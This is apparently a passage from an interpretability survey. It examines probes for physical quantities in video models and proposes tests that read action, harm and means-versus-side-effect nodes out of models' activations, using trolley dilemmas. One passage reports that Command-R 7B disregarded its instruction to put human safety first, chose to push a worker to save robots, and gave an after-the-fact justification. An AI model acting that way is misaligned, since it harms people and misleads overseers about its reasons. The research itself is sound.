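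None of these controls can show that knowledge goes unused, because most of the probes for physical quantities read activations from correct simulated clips, while the failures occur when a generator makes its own videos. A generator might represent gravity accurately when it processes a real throw but inaccurately when it generates one. To find out, researchers would have to probe a failing generation as it happens. Suppose a generated ball falls at half the proper acceleration. If a probe that had passed the other controls read half, the network would be representing the motion in its own mistaken video. If the probe read the proper value, the network would have correct information that its output didn't reflect. Researchers would then have to show that strengthening the correct value repairs the fall, and that an equally large edit in a random direction doesn't.

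### Speed, direction and plausibility against the four tests

Speed is clearly decodable, and in Wan and CogVideoX the encoding carries over to new scenes. Whether the networks use this encoding is unknown, since nobody in these studies managed to change a generated object's speed by editing it. The third test therefore also remains open for the internal variable, because the fine-tuned lamp generators passed it only as whole systems. A probe fitted to collisions between two balls also decoded the speeds of five, which is partial evidence of reuse. Showing that the networks use the same variable for more than one task would require testing a second task, such as predicting when a ball will reach a wall.

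The evidence that video models use a physical quantity is strongest for direction, because editing it made balls change course. In V-JEPA 2, however, the edits have changed only what another probe reads at the same layer. The third test requires more than making a lone ball on an empty floor roll the other way. If there were a block on each side, a ball turned to the right should knock over the right-hand block and leave the other standing. A single edit would then have to change both the motion and the collision, so the experiment would also test reuse, which a lone ball can't do.

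Plausibility can be decoded, but how well depends on the probe and the benchmark. The evidence that networks use it is indirect, because adding noise to a whole layer disturbs much else, and Tang and colleagues adjusted the developing video instead of editing a single variable. The third test hardly applies, because plausibility is a judgment about a clip rather than a property of anything in the scene. An experimenter can change a ball's speed or remove the floor beneath it, but can't change a scene's plausibility while leaving everything else the same.

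There may be no single plausibility variable to reuse. When Tang and colleagues trained a probe on one generator's videos and tested it on another's, it ranked a plausible video above an implausible one only 54% of the time on average. Alam fitted separate probes for the three kinds of violation in IntPhys, and their directions were 76° to 86° apart, which suggests largely separate detectors for different kinds of violation.

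## Reading out actions and effects as the nodes of a causal graph

Judging what somebody did requires knowing about events, which speed and direction alone don't describe. Suppose an agent's action helps some people and harms another, and researchers want to arrange a pretrained model's internal variables for that scene as a causal graph. The graph would need an action node for what the agent did and effect nodes for what followed. It would also need to show which effects lie on the path to the agent's goal and which are by-products, and let researchers work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

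Distinguishing a means from a side effect requires the action node, the effect nodes, the path through them and the alternative to the action. The action node separates harm the agent caused from an accident it only watched, and the effect nodes represent the harm. The path shows whether the agent reached its goal through the harm, and the alternative shows whether the agent made anyone worse off. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a counterfactual account of harm, in which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it.

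### Two trolley graphs

In the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit one person. In another, a bystander can push a large person off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and the impact will stop it.

Let A be 1 if the bystander acts, D be 1 if the trolley changes track, H be 1 if it hits the one person, and L be 1 if the five live. The equations are

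switch: D = A, H = D, L = D

push: H = A, L = H.

In both cases, if the bystander acts, the trolley hits one person and the five live. If the bystander does nothing, the one person is safe and the five die. A record of what happened would therefore look the same for both, and so would the results of an experiment that changed only the action.

The two cases have different outcomes when someone intervenes on H. If the bystander acts but the one person gets clear in time, H = 0. In the switch case, L still equals D, which is 1, so the five live. In the push case, L equals H, which is 0, so the five die. The harm is a means in the push case because the goal fails without it, and a by-product in the switch case because the goal succeeds anyway.

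This test has exceptions. If the bystander pushes two people, either of whom could stop the trolley, blocking one impact leaves the five alive, although the bystander used both people. The readout therefore needs to include the graph's arrows as well as the result of one intervention. Judgements about intention also depend on what the agent believed the graph to be. Someone who pushes a person, wrongly believing that the impact will stop the trolley, is still trying to use that person as a means, even though the actual graph has no arrow from H to L.

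### An interchange test for the two graphs

Interchange interventions could test whether a language model represents this difference. The model would read a story and answer "Do the five survive?" Researchers would then replace its activations for H with those from another story and check whether the new answer matches the equations.

The stories need careful pairing, because the copied activations might contain a finished answer instead of H. These three pairs guard against that.

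| Story the model is reading | Story that supplies H | Value copied | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push: the trolley hits the person, the five live | Switch: the person jumps clear, the five live | Not hit | The five die |
| Switch: the trolley hits the person, the five live | Push: the person falls clear, the five die | Not hit | The five live |
| Push: the person falls clear, the five die | Push: the trolley hits the person but is too heavy to stop, the five die | Hit | The five live |

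In the top and bottom rows, the predicted answer matches neither original story's correct answer. In the middle row, copying a finished answer would wrongly change "live" to "die".

To pass, a model would have to give all three predicted answers on stories not used to locate H, including stories about boulders or floods instead of trolleys. The edit should also change the answer to "Did the trolley hit the person?" but not the answer to "Did the bystander push?", because changing an effect does not change its causes.

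If copying "not hit" made the five die in both kinds of story, the model would probably have linked one person's escape with five deaths without representing the path between them. If the answer did not change, it would not depend on the edited activations, and H might be represented elsewhere. Success only on trolley stories would suggest that the model had learned a famous example.

Even a pass would not show that the model's moral judgements use the path. To test that, researchers could edit the link instead of the event, replacing "diverting the trolley saves the five" with "the impact saves the five", and ask the model whether the bystander used the person. A variant by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson would make a good control. In it, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the impact with the one person stops the trolley. The bystander pulls a switch and touches nobody,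 but the harm is a means of saving the five, as in the push case. A model that reacts only to physical contact would treat the loop case like the ordinary switch case.

This test is a proposal. Researchers have so far worked on separate pieces of it.

### Graphs drawn over activations

The most direct attempt at a readout is Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*. They began with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a list of activations from a few features out of a larger learned set. Theirs had 256 features, of which 13 were active for each prompt, and it worked on activations from the middle of GPT-2 Medium, averaged over the prompt's tokens. For each of three sets of reasoning questions, they took the 64 most frequently active features and fitted

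C ≈ CW,

where each row of C lists the features' values for one prompt, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of an arrow from feature i to feature j. A penalty discouraged loops. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows.

The researchers checked a graph by setting one feature to zero and measuring the change in the features its arrows led to. They divided the effect of zeroing features with many outgoing arrows by the effect of zeroing randomly chosen features. The average ratio was 5.65, compared with about 1 when both sets were random.

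However, that ratio is calculated entirely within the fitted graph. GPT-2 never runs with the edited activations, so the ratio doesn't test the network. The fitted value of feature j is the sum of cᵢWᵢⱼ over all features i, so setting cᵢ to zero changes it by exactly |cᵢWᵢⱼ|. A high ratio is also easy to get, because many of the random features had no outgoing arrows.

The arrows can't be steps in the network's computation either. All 64 features come from the same layer, and activations in a layer depend only on earlier layers. Two features may vary together because something earlier influences both, but neither can cause the other within a single run. A better experiment would be to edit a feature in one layer, run the rest of the network and measure features in a later layer. Researchers would also have to find out what the features stand for, because Meherab and colleagues label them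 only with numbers, and no node in their graphs can be identified as an action or a harm.

### Decoding agents, goals and events

Other studies decode possible nodes but not the causal links between them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid and trained probes to classify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The probes located the agent and the goal, though less accurately on larger grids. The goal here is a location given in the prompt, so it is much easier to decode than the purpose behind someone's action.

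To identify an action, a model has to keep track of who did what to whom. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo et al., 2025) compared sentences in which two people kept or swapped these roles. In four language models, the overall similarity of the activations reflected grammar rather than whether the roles matched. There was little evidence of the roles in any subset of the hidden units, but some attention heads captured them robustly regardless of grammar. The information needed to label an agent is therefore available in these models, although a probe on the hidden units could miss it.

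Events are harder to delimit than people. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories, which another model divided into 23,355 events. Each event was a change within a character, between characters or in the physical world, or some combination of these. Probes predicted the kinds of change in at least the next four events better than guessing from their overall frequency, but they beat predictors that used the text written so far for the next event only. Steering one of the models, OLMo, along a probe's direction raised or lowered the share of events in its stories that involved a change between characters. The same method did not control Gemma comparably, although probes predicted Gemma's next event about as well.

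In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found sparse features that were more active in texts with prominent agents, clear sequences of events or vivid settings. Deleting these features hurt performance on story completion and questions about stories more than deleting random ones did, without a comparable drop on elementary science questions. Language models evidently use these features, but they track how much a passage resembles a story rather than which event is the action and which is its result.

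Features can also respond to a word instead of the thing it describes. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of short phrases, with and without the word "morally". The sparse features that had seemed to detect moral content mostly detected that word. The attention heads used for moral verdicts were equally important for judgements about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. A feature that appeared to mark harm as a means might likewise respond to phrases such as "in order to". A sound test therefore needs stories with the same causal structure but no such phrases.

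### Latent actions in video

Video has no verbs to mark the actions, so researchers try to infer them from what changes between frames. A latent action model has two parts that train together:

z = I(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) and ŝₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, z).

The inverse model, I, receives two successive frames, or their activations, and produces a short code z. The forward model, F, receives only the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later one. Since the code could contain the whole later frame, designers limit how much information it can hold. Genie (2024), which learned from recordings of video games, does this by allowing only a fixed set of codes.

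An advantage of this design is that the code doesn't need to include anything F can already predict from the earlier frame. When someone pushes a person off a bridge, the push may be hard to foresee, but the fall is predictable once it has begun. An ideal code would therefore contain the push and leave the fall to the forward model. This division is close to the one between an action node and its effects.

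But unpredictable changes can also come from things other than actions. Suppose the code is a single number. A robot's movement changes 500 pixels by about one unit each, while trees swaying together in the background change 5,000 pixels by the same amount. The squared error left over is about 5,000 if the code tracks the robot but only about 500 if it tracks the trees, so training pushes the code to track the trees. Limiting the code can therefore make it worse at capturing the action.

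Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, found this problem in simulated walking and running tasks with moving backgrounds, changing colours and a shaking camera. LAPO, an established method, learned poor codes. Their modified version, LAOM, made the true actions about eight times easier to recover with a linear probe, but agents that learned to act from its codes still performed poorly. Adding the true actions for 2.5% of the data during training improved the agents' performance about fourfold, to almost half that of an agent trained on fully labelled data.

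*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng et al., 2026) measured how much of the problem remained by freezing either the background's motion or the agent's motion and recording how much the code changed. The background accounted for 76% of the combined change with LAPO and 40% with LAOM. The paper's own method reduced this to 9% without action labels. It compresses each frame into a small summary and trains that summary to identify its own frame among neighbouring frames in the video. This favours details that differ between frames, such as the position of a moving leg, over a wall that appears in all of them. A flickering lamp would also help identify a frame, so the method relies on the agent changing more distinctively than its surroundings.

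Other researchers direct the model to specific parts of the scene. *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses segmentation to mark the agent's pixels, and *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) divides the scene into separate objects before inferring actions. Both could help with moving backgrounds, but in a trolley scene they would still have to identify which of several moving things is the agent.

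*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on a large collection of online videos, in which people dance, cars enter the picture and the camera moves. The paper acknowledges that "action" has no clear definition in such footage. The model's action codes mostly described changes at particular places in the picture, relative to the camera. The researchers could take the code for a person walking into one video and use it to make a person appear in another, and they could transfer motion from one object to another. They also trained a small controller to translate robot commands into codes, which let the model plan robot tasks nearly as well as models trained with action labels.

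These codes are a promising way to explore alternatives. Starting from the frame before the push, researchers could supply a code for standing still and let the forward model continue. They could also let the push happen and then supply a code that moves the falling person clear of the rails, which would be an intervention on H. But because a code can describe the motion of any object, it doesn't identify which motion was somebody's action. It also contains no goal, so researchers would have to add the judgement that the push was for the sake of the five.

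### Graphs written in words

A language model can write down a causal graph when asked. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes DEMOCRITUS, a system that does this on a large scale. It prompts an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model for topics, then for causal questions and statements about each topic, and converts the statements into triples such as "reduced rainfall, decreases, Indus river discharge". In one run, it extracted 54,514 concepts and 57,390 relations from 90,016 statements.

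Mahadevan describes the results as organised hypotheses, which the system does not check against data or experiments. They are also claims about kinds of events. Such a graph might include "drought reduces river trade", but a model would have to derive a claim about a single case, such as "this push saved those five people", from the details of a story.

Researchers can also start from a graph and have a language model write the story. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses two templates that match the trolley graphs. In one, the harm is a means and lies on the chain from the action to the good outcome, while in the other it is a side effect and shares a common cause with the good outcome. GPT-4 filled in the templates to produce 50 scenarios, each with eight versions that also varied whether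 the harm was avoidable and whether the agent acted or failed to act.

GPT-4 could not reliably keep a means distinct from a side effect when it wrote both versions in one response, so the team requested them separately. This is direct evidence that GPT-4, now a very old model, had difficulty with the same distinction that the readout has to make. When people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 judged a selection of the finished stories, all of them tended to find harm less permissible as a means than as a side effect. However, the stories about means that are printed in the paper contain the phrase "As a means to", so the models might have responded to those words without working out the causal structure.

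*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 62 moral stories from published psychology experiments, which avoids the problem of a single template. People generally prefer harm as a side effect to harm as a means, but no model clearly showed this preference. In a separate task, an early GPT-3.5 model labelled the stories' moral factors, including whether the harm was a means, with 70.9% accuracy after seeing a few examples. A model's ability to name a causal structure may therefore not match that structure's influence on its verdicts, so researchers need to test both.

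More recent models respond very differently to the two classic trolley cases. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models a range of moral dilemmas. All ten pulled the switch in more than 90% of runs, but nine usually declined to push, even when their instructions ranked reducing deaths first. The models seem sensitive to whether harm is used as a means, but pushing also involves physical contact, and both stories are famous. Testing the models on Thomson's loop would help to separate these explanations.

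### How much of the graph researchers have recovered

| Part of the graph | Shown | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action | Some attention heads track who did what to whom, and video codes capture the movements of simulated bodies | Picking out one person's action in an ordinary scene |
| What follows from it | Probes decode some facts and the kind of event coming next, and forward models predict the results of a code | Reading the effects of one action as separate, linked nodes |
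| Means or by-product | Models' verdicts differ between stories written with the two structures | Finding the path in the activations and showing that the verdict depends on it |
| What would have happened otherwise | Models answer many written counterfactual questions, and video models can continue a scene with a different code | Editing the action inside a language model and getting the right change in every effect |

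### Choosing the nodes

The most basic objection is that there is no agreed list of variables. The same activations can be divided into features in many ways, and Joshi and colleagues argue that even features people can interpret need not be the only valid set. Their partial answer is to choose variables by what they allow an investigator to do. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, a defender of the readout can say that the choice of variables depends on the question being asked. Separating a means from a side effect requires the action, the harm, the goal and a way to block the harm, but not a complete inventory of the scene.

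This reply works only if the stories vary those things separately. If every harm that serves as a means also involves physical contact, researchers can't tell which of the two an internal variable stands for. They could supply the variables instead of searching for them, as Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) did in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*. Their small network receives labels for who is affected, how many there are and which outcome they belong to, and it matches 77% of human choices in trolley-style dilemmas. But because its nodes were supplied, its success is no evidence that pretrained models form such nodes by themselves.

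Even if researchers agreed on the variables, they would still have to decide how finely to divide an event. The push could be a single event or a series in which the bystander's arms move, the person falls, the trolley strikes and the wheels stop. Jung and colleagues instructed their annotating model to group closely connected changes and leave out minor steps, which is sensible for studying plots. The same rule could merge the footbridge case's push, impact and rescue into one node, and the graph would then no longer show the means of the rescue.

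The choice of which event to call the harm can change whether it counts as a means or a by-product. If the harm is "the trolley hits the person", it is a means, because the five would die without it. If the harm is "the person dies", it is a by-product, because the five would live even if the person survived the impact. One of Fränken and colleagues' stories has the same ambiguity. An architect has to close a park to renovate it, which disappoints the residents. The renovation depends on the closure but not on the disappointment. The template treats the closure and the disappointment as one harm and labels it a means.

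A defender can answer that people have this difficulty too. Philosophers call it the problem of closeness, and they disagree about which descriptions of a harm should count. A readout could give the result for each description, with H as the impact in one graph and the death in another. Researchers could then use causal abstraction to check that the coarse and fine graphs make compatible predictions. This would make the ambiguity visible, but someone would still have to decide which description matters morally.

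### Finding the nodes and trusting what a model writes

A node may also be spread across many dimensions of the network. In V-JEPA 2, even the direction of a rolling ball takes up dozens of dimensions, and an event such as a push involves several people and objects. The defender can reply that a node is whatever plays the right causal role, however many dimensions it occupies. Researchers can swap a large block of activations as easily as a single feature, but the swap is less precise because a larger block is more likely to carry other information along with H. The middle row of the interchange table would help detect that extra information.

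If a language model assembles its answers on demand, its activations may contain no node for H until someone asks about the impact. Researchers could take the reading after the question, but they might then recover a small graph for each question and have to check whether the graphs agree. If the model represented the impact as necessary when asked about the five survivors but not when asked whether the push was permissible, there would be no single graph to read out.

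Having a model write its causal graph in words avoids the problem of locating the nodes inside the model, but the graph may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Singh and colleagues give an example from Command-R 7B. The model was instructed to put human safety above robot safety, yet it chose to push a worker off a ledge to save four robots, explaining that the robots could then help in future human rescues. The required format put the action before the justification, so the model wrote its causal explanation too late for it to influence the choice.

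One remedy is to have the model write the graph first, so that researchers can then edit it as they could edit an agent's notes. If they changed the written link from "the impact saves the five" to "the diversion saves the five", a model that relied on the graph should stop concluding that the bystander used the person as a means.

Developers can go further and make the answer depend on the graph by design. *Speech World Model* (Zhou, Lian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with four hand-chosen nodes for an utterance: its setting, the speaker's state of mind, the kind of speech act and the intention behind it. In one version, the language model that writes the reply receives only instructions and a written summary of the graph, so information about the recording can reach the reply only through those nodes. A similar system for moral cases could have nodes for the action, the harm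 and the goal. People could inspect and correct its graph, but its designers would have built the graph in rather than read it out of a pretrained model. The graph could also leave out anything the designers hadn't thought to include, such as whether the person on the footbridge had agreed to jump.
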